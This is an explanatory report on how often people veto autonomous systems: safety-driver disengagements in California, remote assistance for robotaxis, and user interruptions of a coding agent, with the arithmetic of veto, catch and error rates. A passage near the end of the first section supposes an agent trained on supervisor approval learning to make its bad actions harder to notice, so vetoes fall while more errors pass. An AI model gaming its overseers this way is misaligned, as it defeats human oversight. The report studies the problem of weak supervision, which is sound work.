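# How often people veto autonomous systems in use, and what the systems learn from it

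## What is a human veto, and what does a veto rate measure?

A human veto occurs when a person stops, refuses or replaces an action that an autonomous system has proposed or begun. Self-driving cars on test, software that proposes military targets and AI programs that write and run code can all allow vetoes. Companies, regulators and armed forces count some of them, mostly in reports on their own systems. A low count may mean that the system works well or that the person in charge has stopped paying attention.

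Here are three invented but ordinary examples of a human veto. A company is testing a self-driving car on a city street with an employee, the safety driver, behind the wheel. A cyclist drifts into the lane, the car does not slow, and the safety driver grabs the wheel. Targeting software proposes a strike on a building, and an officer who knows that a family has moved in rejects the strike. A programmer asks a coding assistant to tidy up a project, the assistant proposes a command that would delete a folder of data, and the programmer clicks no.

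The car, the targeting software and the coding assistant are agents, systems that choose actions and carry them out. The targeting software barely qualifies, because people may carry out the strikes. The safety driver, the officer and the programmer each vetoed something. They are supervisors, people who can stop, refuse or correct an agent while it works.

Interventions include vetoes, as well as corrections and help that the supervisor gives while the task continues. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) places intervention between shutting a system down and letting it run. An intervention button would pause the automation for a preset time and could also resume it, whereas an emergency stop requires a full and possibly awkward restart. Many interventions are unrelated to mistakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in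 practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 human interruptions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by reason. In 32%, the person was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, the person already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5%, the person had changed the requirements.

In an escalation, unlike a veto, the agent itself decides to stop and consult a person. Some published measures combine escalations with other interventions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, defines the intervention rate as the share of time steps at which an intervention is active, averaged over many runs, and counts both stops and requests for help as interventions. A robot that often asks for help could therefore get the same score as one that people often have to halt.

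"Disengagement", the term used in self-driving tests, also mixes vetoes with other events. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined it as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology had detected a failure or when safe operation required the test driver to take over at once. Companies had to state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated each one. Only the disengagements that a person initiated are vetoes, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) focuses on those that human drivers initiated in 2022 and 2023.

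### Waiting for a yes, or acting unless someone says no

A supervisor can hold a veto in two ways. The agent either has to wait for approval before it acts, or goes ahead unless someone objects within a set period, called a veto window.

The distinction goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people and computers could share control of remote undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. The report introduced a widely used scale of ten levels of automation. The table below condenses the version Sheridan published in 1987, as reprinted in the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), and adds a last column showing what happens if the person says nothing.

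| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does the whole task | Nothing happens |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a short list, or one suggestion | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request, or when it decides to | The action has already happened |
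| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The action has already happened |

At level 5, the system acts only if a person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the system carries it out. From level 7 up, the person may learn of the action but cannot approve or veto it.

Aviation researchers have older names for much the same pair: management by consent, where the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees, and management by exception, where it can start actions on its own and the pilot steps in to object. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. They leaned more towards exception when time was short, when workload was high and when the task mattered less. A flight-simulator study, *Task partitioning effects in semi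 automated human machine system performance* (2014), suggests why. Twelve professional pilots had to track, monitor and target at once. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot had the final say over releasing the weapon. In another, the computer did everything, including the release. Pilots made more tracking errors when they did the targeting by hand than with either degree of automation.

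Consent is meaningful only if the person understands what they are agreeing to. To test whether pilots do, Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents and studied the effects of time pressure, display design and type of conflict. The supervisor also needs the authority to refuse. The National Research Council cites the Airbus A320, whose flight computers keep the aircraft within limits that the crew can override only by switching some of those computers off. On the MD-11 and the Boeing 777, the crew can override the corresponding limits. If people cannot override a system, its veto rate is zero however badly it behaves.

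The arrangement also affects the record. Approval before action produces an explicit answer to every proposal, even if the supervisor gave it without reading the proposal. With a veto window, a supervisor who watched closely and was content leaves the same record as one who wasn't watching.

### Per mile, per turn, per request

A veto rate is the number of vetoes divided by another quantity, and that denominator varies a great deal. In the first round of California reports, Google's test drivers took over for safety 69 times between September 2014 and November 2015, according to Automotive Fleet. That count becomes a rate only when divided by the distance driven. The state's motor vehicle department reported that all companies testing there drove more than 9 million miles in total in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026). The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog calculated from the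 department's data that the self-driving company Nuro averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025, a rise from about 0.5 to about 1.5 disengagements per thousand miles.

Miles measure exposure, but they are a poor guide to how many decisions the car had to make. A safety driver may have no reason to consider a veto during an hour on an empty motorway, yet can have dozens within a few city blocks. Nuro's worse figure could be due to worse software, harder routes or more cautious safety drivers.

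Among software agents, the veto rate for a single product can vary widely with the choice of denominator. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users refuse 3% of the individual permission requests they see but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. An earlier Anthropic study counted interruptions by turn, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks the user something or is interrupted. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. None of these figures is the true rate, because each depends on the unit being counted. If a session has ten turns with eight permission requests each, and the programmer refuses one request in the whole session, that is one veto per session, a veto in 10% of turns, and a veto on 1.25% of requests.

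An intervention rate can also be measured as a share of time. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) tested a driving function that adapts to the driver's corrections, and defined its intervention rate as the share of driving time during which an intervention was active. On this measure, one long correction can count as much as many brief ones. For changes to the set speed, the rate fell from 39.76% to 12.42% with the learning version. That result also depends on which changes were counted, because the learning version automatically carried earlier speed changes over to the next drive, and the researchers then counted only new ones. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the driver still has to act, but it makes the rate hard to compare with a count of takeovers.

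Converting between such rates requires the missing quantities, such as requests per turn or decisions per mile, and publishers often leave them out.

### The arithmetic of a veto rate

If a supervisor says yes or no to each of a large number of proposed actions, three quantities determine how many the supervisor vetoes.

The error rate, e, is the share of proposed actions that should be vetoed. A workable standard is whether a careful supervisor with all the relevant facts would veto the action. The catch rate, h, is the share of those actions that the actual supervisor vetoes. The false refusal rate, f, is the share of acceptable actions that the supervisor vetoes anyway, through caution, misunderstanding or a change of mind.

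Bad actions make up a share e of the total, and the supervisor stops a share h of them, which contributes e·h. Acceptable actions make up the remaining 1 − e, and the supervisor stops a share f of those, which contributes (1 − e)·f. Every veto falls into one group or the other, so the veto rate V is their sum:

V = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The quantity that usually matters for safety is the share of all actions that are bad and go through, which is e·(1 − h). The formula for V does not include this term.

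Two supervisors can therefore report the same rate while very different things happen under them:

| | Careful supervisor, good agent | Inattentive supervisor, poor agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate e | 3% | 20% |
| Catch rate h | 90% | 15% |
| False refusal rate f | 0.3% | 0% |
| Vetoes of bad actions, e·h | 2.7% | 3% |
| Vetoes of acceptable actions, (1 − e)·f | about 0.3% | 0% |
| Veto rate V | about 3% | 3% |
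| Bad actions that pass, e·(1 − h) | 0.3% | 17% |

The supervisor lets through 0.3 wrong actions in every 100 with the good agent and 17 with the poor one, more than fifty times as many. Someone who knows only that V is 3% cannot tell which agent they have, because one equation cannot determine three unknowns. V does not even set a minimum for the error rate. If f were 3%, the agent might be making no errors, in which case every veto would be a mistake by the supervisor.

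### Measuring what the supervisor missed

The most direct remedy is to plant known bad actions among the real ones and use the share that the supervisor refuses as an estimate of h. Anthropic did this in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, although they knew they were being evaluated. Because the danger was obvious, people probably catch subtler faults less often than this.

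Once h is known, the formula turns round to give the error rate:

e = (V − f) / (h − f)

The 3% refusal rate from ordinary use and the 13.6% from the test can't be combined to estimate how often Claude Code is wrong, because they come from different people and different kinds of command. Combining them anyway shows how much the result depends on f, the rate of false refusals, which planted errors do not measure. The calculated error rate is 22% if f is zero, just under 9% if f is 2%, and zero if f is 3%.

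In a later audit, someone checks a random sample of the actions that the supervisor approved, with more time or better information. In the worked example, 200 approved actions would contain about 35 bad ones under the inattentive supervisor and most likely one or none under the careful one. Checking a sample of the vetoed actions as well would show how many vetoes were justified, and the two samples together with V would give all three unknowns. The samples have to be random for this to work. Anthropic had a model re-grade real sessions, drawn from a pool that its safety systems had already flagged, for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found serious cases in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those where an automatic check had replaced the prompts. These percentages compare the two modes within the flagged pool and do not carry over to everyday use.

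Auditing vetoes in a moving car is difficult because the takeover removes the evidence of what the car would have done. Developers can rerun the recorded scene in a simulator with the automated system still in control. If the simulated car hits the cyclist, the veto belongs under e·h, and if it brakes in time, the veto belongs under (1 − e)·f. The reliability of this result depends on how realistically the cyclist is simulated. Replaying takeovers also can't uncover the dangerous moments when the safety driver did nothing, so someone has to look for those separately, for example among near misses.

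Asking supervisors how well they are doing is a poor substitute for measuring it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks rather than looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault.

### Why a veto rate falls

The welcome explanation for a falling veto rate is that the agent has improved, which lowers e. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall in interventions is encouraging because the success rate rose. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* likewise pairs the intervention rate with the success rate.

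When a supervisor pays less attention, h falls, and V falls with it even though the agent has not changed. In Anthropic's planted-command test, the catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Standing permissions, by contrast, remove decisions from the count. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Such a rule lowers the number of vetoes per session if the user would have refused any of the commands it covers, but the rate per request can move either way. If the rules mostly clear away harmless requests, the remaining ones are riskier on average and people may refuse a larger share of them. Supervision would then appear looser when measured per session and tighter when measured per request, even in the same log.

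The definition can also change. California approved new rules on 28 April 2026 that drop disengagement reports. Companies testing with a safety driver must instead report takeovers that respond to a system failure, which the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* defines as a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Precautionary takeovers no longer count. The department said the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists vehicle immobilizations and hard braking among the new measures. A drop from the old count to the new one would not show that the cars had improved. Companies also had some room to decide what to report under the old rules, because the department describes the count as covering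 any deactivation, including routine ones, while the text of the regulation covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required.

Lastly, the agent may have learned to win approval. If developers train it on supervisors' decisions, the training signal is whether a person approved the action, which is not quite the same as whether the action was right. The approval rate will rise if the agent makes fewer errors, but also if its errors become harder to notice. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 proposed actions are bad, and the supervisor vetoes half of the bad ones and no good ones. The veto rate is 5%, and 5 bad actions pass. If training cuts the bad actions to 4 and the supervisor still catches half, the veto rate falls to 2% and 2 bad actions pass. If training instead leaves all 10 but makes them look so plausible that the supervisor catches only 2, the veto rate also falls to 2%,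 but 8 bad actions pass.

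## How often do safety drivers take over from self-driving cars?

In the year to November 2025, self-driving test cars in California averaged about 19,200 miles per disengagement at Waymo, 60,700 at Zoox and 650 at Nuro. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives these averages, based on reports the companies filed with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The averages include some disengagements initiated by the car itself, so they are not pure veto rates.

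### What California counted

Since 2014, California has required companies that test with a safety driver to report disengagements, and it extended the requirement to driverless testing when it first allowed such testing in 2018. By June 2026, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports that 20 permit holders drove no test miles on public roads in the year to November 2024.

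Each report covered December through November. The California Code of Regulations required the company to explain the cause of every disengagement in plain language and state the kind of road it happened on. The company also had to report how many miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode each month. Advice from a remote assistant did not count as a disengagement if the car kept driving itself.

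According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the reports left out testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation. They also left out systems below Level 3 on the driving automation scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the person must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over within the area and conditions it was built for.

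The largest omission from the disengagement reports is commercial service. Companies with a deployment permit, which lets them offer rides to the public, did not have to report disengagements on those trips. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. All companies combined logged about 22.6 million test miles in the three reporting years to November 2025, so even if Waymo had driven all of those, the reports would cover little more than a third of its miles.

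### The latest figures, and Waymo's since 2017

| Company, year to November 2025 | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 0.016 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 0.052 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 1.55 |

Consumer Watchdog does not say whether the three companies' 4.72 million miles include driverless ones, but they probably don't. Of the state's total of just over 9 million test miles, 4.192 million were driverless. That leaves roughly 4.8 million with a safety driver, which is close to the three companies' total. Driverless cars have no safety driver to take over, so dividing the disengagements of all companies' supervised cars by 9 million miles instead of 4.8 million would wrongly cut the rate nearly in half.

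The share of test miles driven without a safety driver also changes a lot from year to year. In the year to November 2023, cars drove 5,801,069 miles with a safety driver and 3,267,792 without, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles*. The next year, they drove 3,945,171 miles with a safety driver and 552,895 without.

Nuro's decline from 2,044 miles per disengagement the year before is too large to be chance, given that the two averages are based on 103 and 244 disengagements. Consumer Watchdog published the comparison while criticising a ballot measure from Uber, Nuro's robotaxi partner, but the arithmetic is right. Zoox's average is less certain because it is based on only 20 disengagements. If disengagements happen independently and at a steady rate, the 95% interval for Zoox's long-run average is about 39,000 to 99,000 miles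 per disengagement.

Waymo's average miles per disengagement has risen and fallen. It rose from 5,600 in 2017 to 11,000 in 2018, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), an article by Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars. The 2018 figure is based on 1.26 million miles of driving, according to Automotive Fleet. By 2020 the average had reached 29,945 miles, according to Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. In 2021 Waymo's disengagements jumped from 21 to 292, about one every 7,900 miles. Waymo said this was because it had introduced a new vehicle, according to techyes' *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021*, a repost of an article from The Verge. Waymo also drove more than three times as far that year. Its 2025 average is still well below its 2020 average, but this is weak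 evidence about whether the cars drive better now.

### Why the DMV warns against comparing companies

The DMV intends the reports to give insight into each company's operations and says they are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". It doesn't explain why in its announcements, but several reasons follow from how companies compile the data.

Companies decide for themselves what counts as a disengagement, as The Robot Report points out. They also had to name the kind of road for each disengagement but only had to give total miles, so an outsider can count the disengagements on city streets but can't calculate the rate per mile there.

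Comparing one company's figures over time also has problems. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that both the technology and the threshold at which a car disengages automatically may change, even within a year. Test software constantly checks itself, and Templeton explains that developers often have it hand back control as a precaution after a fault it could have handled. If engineers make those checks stricter, the number of disengagements will rise even if the car drives exactly as before.

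Safety drivers also have thresholds for taking over. Templeton writes that companies train them to take over if they feel at all uncomfortable, so many takeovers turn out to be unnecessary. In terms of the earlier formula, test programmes accept a high false refusal rate, f, to get a high catch rate, h. That is sensible on a public road, because missing a necessary takeover can kill someone, while a needless one does very little harm. But a company could improve its published average by telling its drivers to wait a little longer, which would make the testing more dangerous.

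### Replaying takeovers in simulation

Waymo replays takeovers in a simulator to separate the necessary ones from the rest. Its engineers check each result for collisions and near misses, according to VentureBeat's *Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 18 accidents over 20 months*. If they see room for improvement, they change the software and test the change. Waymo then adds the scene to a library of scenarios for testing later versions.

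The replay may show that nothing was wrong, or that another driver caused the trouble. It may also show the car doing something undesirable but harmless, or something dangerous that by luck caused no collision, such as weaving out of its lane when nobody was there. Templeton's list ends with contacts, which range from a light touch to a fatal crash. The disengagement count weights all of these equally.

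In 2020, Waymo published results from more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it with a trained safety driver at the wheel. It listed every real collision and minor contact, along with every contact that simulations predicted would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. A good safety driver prevents contacts that the software's mistakes would have caused, so real collisions measure how well the car and driver do together. Including the predicted contacts comes closer to measuring the software alone.

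Waymo concedes that its simulated replays can't predict exactly what would have happened without the driver's takeover. It argues that they can be more realistic than invented scenes because everything up to the takeover is real. But everything after that point is simulated, and Waymo is evaluating its own car.

Simulation results could considerably change estimates of how often safety drivers need to take over. If, hypothetically, only one in ten of Waymo's 174 disengagements in 2025 had prevented a contact, its cars would have averaged about 190,000 miles between necessary takeovers, ten times the published figure. California's rule did not require companies to report simulation results, and Templeton noted in 2019 that Waymo had not published its number of necessary interventions for a long time.

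### Do disengagement rates predict crashes?

The available studies do not establish that a company with fewer disengagements per mile will have fewer crashes. They mostly examine whether past crashes involved a disengagement. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) linked California's crash reports to its disengagement reports and found a disengagement in about 35% of the crashes in autonomous mode.

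*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examined the reasons for 41 disengagements in crashes. Operators initiated 19 (46%) as a precaution, and 16 (39%) were reactions to a reckless road user nearby. The researchers devised these categories because California did not prescribe uniform terms, and they could not always tell whether the operator or the car had acted. Some disengagements described in the crash reports were missing from the disengagement reports, so the official count was incomplete even for events that ended in a collision.

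Neither result measures how likely a crash is after a disengagement, or whether companies with high disengagement rates crash more. A proper test would compare disengagement rates with later crash rates across many companies, but most test fleets are too small for that. Templeton estimates that human drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. At that rate, Waymo's test miles in 2025 would produce about seven crashes and Nuro's fewer than one, so chance would obscure any real difference between their crash rates.

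Mileage is often missing as well. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not the miles their cars drive or whether a person was at the wheel, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Waymo releases its driverless mileage voluntarily.

A simple count of disengagements can hide cases where the disengagement itself led to a crash. The California State Assembly describes one from October 2021, when a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down. The software had mistaken a tiny rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. Any safety driver would have had almost no time to respond.

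Cruise averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement in 2020, almost as many as Waymo. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. An average from ordinary test driving is of very little help in predicting how a car will handle such a rare situation, though one accident can't show that disengagement rates are useless.

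### The measures that replaced disengagements

California's new rules became final in April 2026, though the state phased in some of the duties. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting was to begin on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published any results.

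What a company reports now depends on its permit:

| Permit | Takeovers after a system failure | Hard braking | Immobilizations | Miles and collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Driverless testing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial deployment | Mainly Level 3 | No | Levels 4 and 5 | Yes |

A hard-braking event must cut the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Only events on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more count. This measure covers a danger that takeover counts can easily miss, which is that the car brakes so sharply that the vehicle behind hits it. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to research that the Assembly's paper cites. But like a takeover,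 hard braking is ambiguous, because the car may have braked for no reason or to avoid hitting a child.

An immobilization is a stop in an active traffic lane after which a driverless car can't continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, but according to the Assembly's paper, they ultimately completed their trips. A stop wouldn't count under the new definition if the car then drove away by itself, no matter how long it had stopped or how much traffic it had blocked.

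The third measure, takeovers after a system failure, is the closest to the old count but much narrower. The California DMV adopted it after companies objected to reporting routine takeovers and argued that other measures were more closely related to safety. Their objection was reasonable, since many precautionary takeovers reveal nothing about the car. But of the 41 disengagements in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, 35 were either precautionary or reactions to reckless road users, and most of those would probably not count under this measure. The collisions would still appear in crash reports, but similar takeovers that prevented a collision might not be reported anywhere.

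It is also unclear how companies will classify bad decisions by a system that is otherwise working. Suppose a car detects a cyclist, misjudges where the cyclist is heading and drives on until the safety driver brakes. The rule's definition of a failure includes degraded performance, so one company might report the misjudgement as a failure, but another might call the takeover a precaution. If so, the new figures will be as hard to compare as the old ones and will leave out some of the most important vetoes.

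### Takeovers by owners of driver-assistance systems

Tesla owners can use a system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while they supervise it. This is Level 2 driver assistance, so California's disengagement reports never covered it, and the new measures don't either. Tesla had a state permit to test more advanced automation, but it logged no autonomous test miles on California's public roads in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, according to EVXL's *Tesla vs. Waymo* (2026), citing a Reuters investigation. The state's data therefore include no Tesla figure to compare with Waymo's 19,234 miles.

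Crowd-sourced logs, in which owners record their own takeovers, can't fill this gap on their own. The contributors are volunteers, who may be keener on the technology than most owners, and they choose when to switch the system on and which takeovers to call serious. A falling takeover rate might reflect better software, or owners might have learned to avoid the junctions where the system performs badly.

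Owners also intervene for reasons that have little to do with safety. In the test of an adaptive driving function described earlier, many of the changes to the set speed were presumably a matter of taste. A driver who isn't watching the road, like the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test crash, may also fail to take over when necessary. To calculate a useful takeover rate for owners, researchers would need to know the miles driven with the system on, the kind of road and the reason for each takeover. They would also need some way to check for dangerous moments when nobody intervened.

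## How often do driverless vehicles need remote staff?

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to take over. When its software cannot determine what to do, it requests guidance from a remote assistance agent, a person in an operations centre who provides advice while the car keeps driving itself. Nobody outside the companies knows how often today's cars do this. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies that operate autonomous vehicles in the United States how often it happens, and none gave a rate.

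### From the vehicle's question to its next move

The vehicle initiates requests for help from remote staff. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) gives the example of a driverless truck that encounters an unusual road closure and requests advice from Aurora's staff in Texas or Pennsylvania. A Motional robotaxi typically stops or slows to a crawl, then sends a description of the scene and a plan for getting past. Waymo's software sends each request to an available agent certified for that kind of question. The agents wait in a shared pool and do not watch particular cars.

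Some requests need only a yes or no from the agent, or a check on whether the cabin is clean. In others, the agent approves the vehicle's plan or suggests a different path. At a blocked pick-up area, for instance, a Motional agent might suggest two lane changes in a row so that the car doesn't have to wait for traffic to clear. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that agents answer requests in seconds, on average. The car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime.

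The vehicle then compares the advice with what its sensors show, and uses, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. If nobody answers, an Aurora truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. If the advice doesn't solve the problem, a Motional car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it.

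When a vehicle requests help from remote staff, it is escalating a decision, and only some of their answers are vetoes. May Mobility's vehicles need approval for driving choices that go beyond their pre-approved behaviour, so an agent who withholds approval vetoes the plan. Telling a Waymo car what an object is doesn't veto anything. The vehicle can also reject the agent's advice, which reverses the usual arrangement of a person vetoing the system.

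In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the car over a video link. Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff can't or don't do this. Waymo has built a tool that lets an agent prompt a stranded car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla does allow remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

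### Seven companies and no rate

Markey asked how many sessions took place per vehicle-mile or per trip, and in what proportion of them a person's input changed the vehicle's driving plan. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the replies, has as its first finding that every company refused to disclose the frequency. Their letters handled the question in different ways:

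| Company | Reply on how often sessions occur |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency varies |
| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, isn't comparable between companies and could mislead; it is also confidential |
| Motional | No rate, but a breakdown of what the sessions were about |
| Nuro | Details could harm security or privacy, or reveal proprietary information |
| Tesla | Skipped the question; some answers would reveal trade secrets |
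| Waymo | The raw number is "not material" to understanding performance, and the data are trade secrets |
| Zoox | No figure and no reason |

Waymo gave the most complete argument for withholding the number. Its cars send requests for help in ambiguous situations even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of these requests before an agent answers. The number of requests therefore depends heavily on the escalation threshold, the level of uncertainty that triggers a request, much as California's disengagement counts depended on how cautious the cars' self-checks were.

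This is a good reason not to judge a company by its raw count of requests, but a weak reason not to answer Markey's other question, about the share of sessions in which a person changed the plan, because that share would leave out most of the precautionary requests. Waymo withheld that share too. It also argued that the data would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the number reveals little about how well the system performs. A detailed breakdown by city and time of day might be sensitive, but a single national average would reveal much less.

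A useful rate needs to specify which events it counts. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 miles and sends 5,000 requests. The cars resolve 4,500 themselves and staff answer the other 500. Of those answers, 200 change what the car was going to do. The company could truthfully report one session every 2, 20 or 50 miles, depending on whether it counts all requests, those staff answered, or only those where the answer changed the car's plan.

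Motional's breakdown of its remote interactions reveals little without a total. In 2022, about 90% of them were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles, and by March 2026 the share was about 6%. If other kinds of request had stayed constant, the total would have fallen by nearly 90%. But the total could also have stayed the same while other requests rose more than ninefold. Motional attributes the drop in share to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance, so some real improvement is likely, but its size is unknown.

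Whether frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, as Markey's office argues, depends on what the help is for. A car that often asks for confirmation, and would have made the right choice anyway, relies on its staff much less than one that rarely asks but can't move until someone answers.

### Since the inquiry

Senator Edward J. Markey also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office promised a bill with standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, for transmission delays and for reporting. As of early December 2026, Markey does not appear to have introduced it, and none of the seven companies appears to have published a rate of remote assistance.

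Another bill in Congress, the AV Safety Data Act, would make companies report their miles, unplanned stoppages and injuries. Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced it in January 2026. The mileage would at least provide a denominator for calculating rates. In July, a House member from California introduced a bill to keep autonomous vehicles out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first* (2026).

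A bill on driverless trucks and buses comes closest to regulating the workload of remote staff. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the version that the House transportation committee approved by 62 votes to 2 in May. Remote staff would have to work in the United States, and time spent monitoring a vehicle would count towards the legal limits on driving hours. A new committee would also consider how many vehicles one person can safely be responsible for. To answer that, the new committee would almost certainly need to know how often the vehicles send requests for help and how long each request takes.

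### What Waymo's staffing implies

Waymo did give Markey enough information to roughly estimate the maximum number of requests its staff can answer. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. Its fleet of more than 3,000 cars drove over 4 million miles a week without a human driver. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, so the cars drove about 340 miles per agent-hour.

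If an answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, and agents are busy half the time, each agent would give 60 answers an hour. That would be one answer for every 5.7 miles. Waymo's cars drove about 10 miles for each paid trip, including miles driven between passengers, so there would be nearly two answers per paid trip.

In general, if an answer takes t seconds and agents are busy for a share u of their time, then:

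miles per answer = 340 × t / (3,600 × u)

| Time per answer | Busy 25% of the time | Busy 50% | Busy 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.8 miles | 1.9 miles | 1.2 miles |
| 30 seconds | 11.3 miles | 5.7 miles | 3.5 miles |
| 60 seconds | 22.7 miles | 11.3 miles | 7.1 miles |

Each figure is an upper limit on how often staff could answer under those assumptions, not an estimate of how often they do. Agents also check cabins and deal with collisions, which leaves less time for questions about driving. The limit applies only to answers, so cars could make requests more often than that. If cars resolved nine in ten requests by themselves and these took no staff time, a limit of one answer every 5.7 miles would allow one request every 0.6 miles.

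Requests arrive unevenly, so agents can't be busy all the time. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its staff are and will cut the number of available robotaxis if necessary. If 1,000 Waymo cars requested help at once and each request took 30 seconds to answer, 70 agents would need about seven minutes to answer them all. The San Francisco power cut described earlier may have caused a surge in requests, though the number of stops doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an agent.

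Cruise disclosed more than any of the seven companies. In November 2023, soon after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, it told CNBC that its cars started a remote session every four to five miles. It had about one remote agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, said that sessions took up 2–4% of driverless time and that the cars resolved many of them before a person looked at them.

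These figures are reasonably consistent. If Cruise's cars averaged 10 mph in city traffic, they would have taken 24 to 30 minutes to cover four to five miles, and 2–4% of that time is roughly 30 to 70 seconds per session. With 15 to 20 cars each, agents would have had a session open 30% to 80% of the time. So the assumptions of 30 seconds per session and half of agents' time are plausible for a robotaxi company, at least in 2023.

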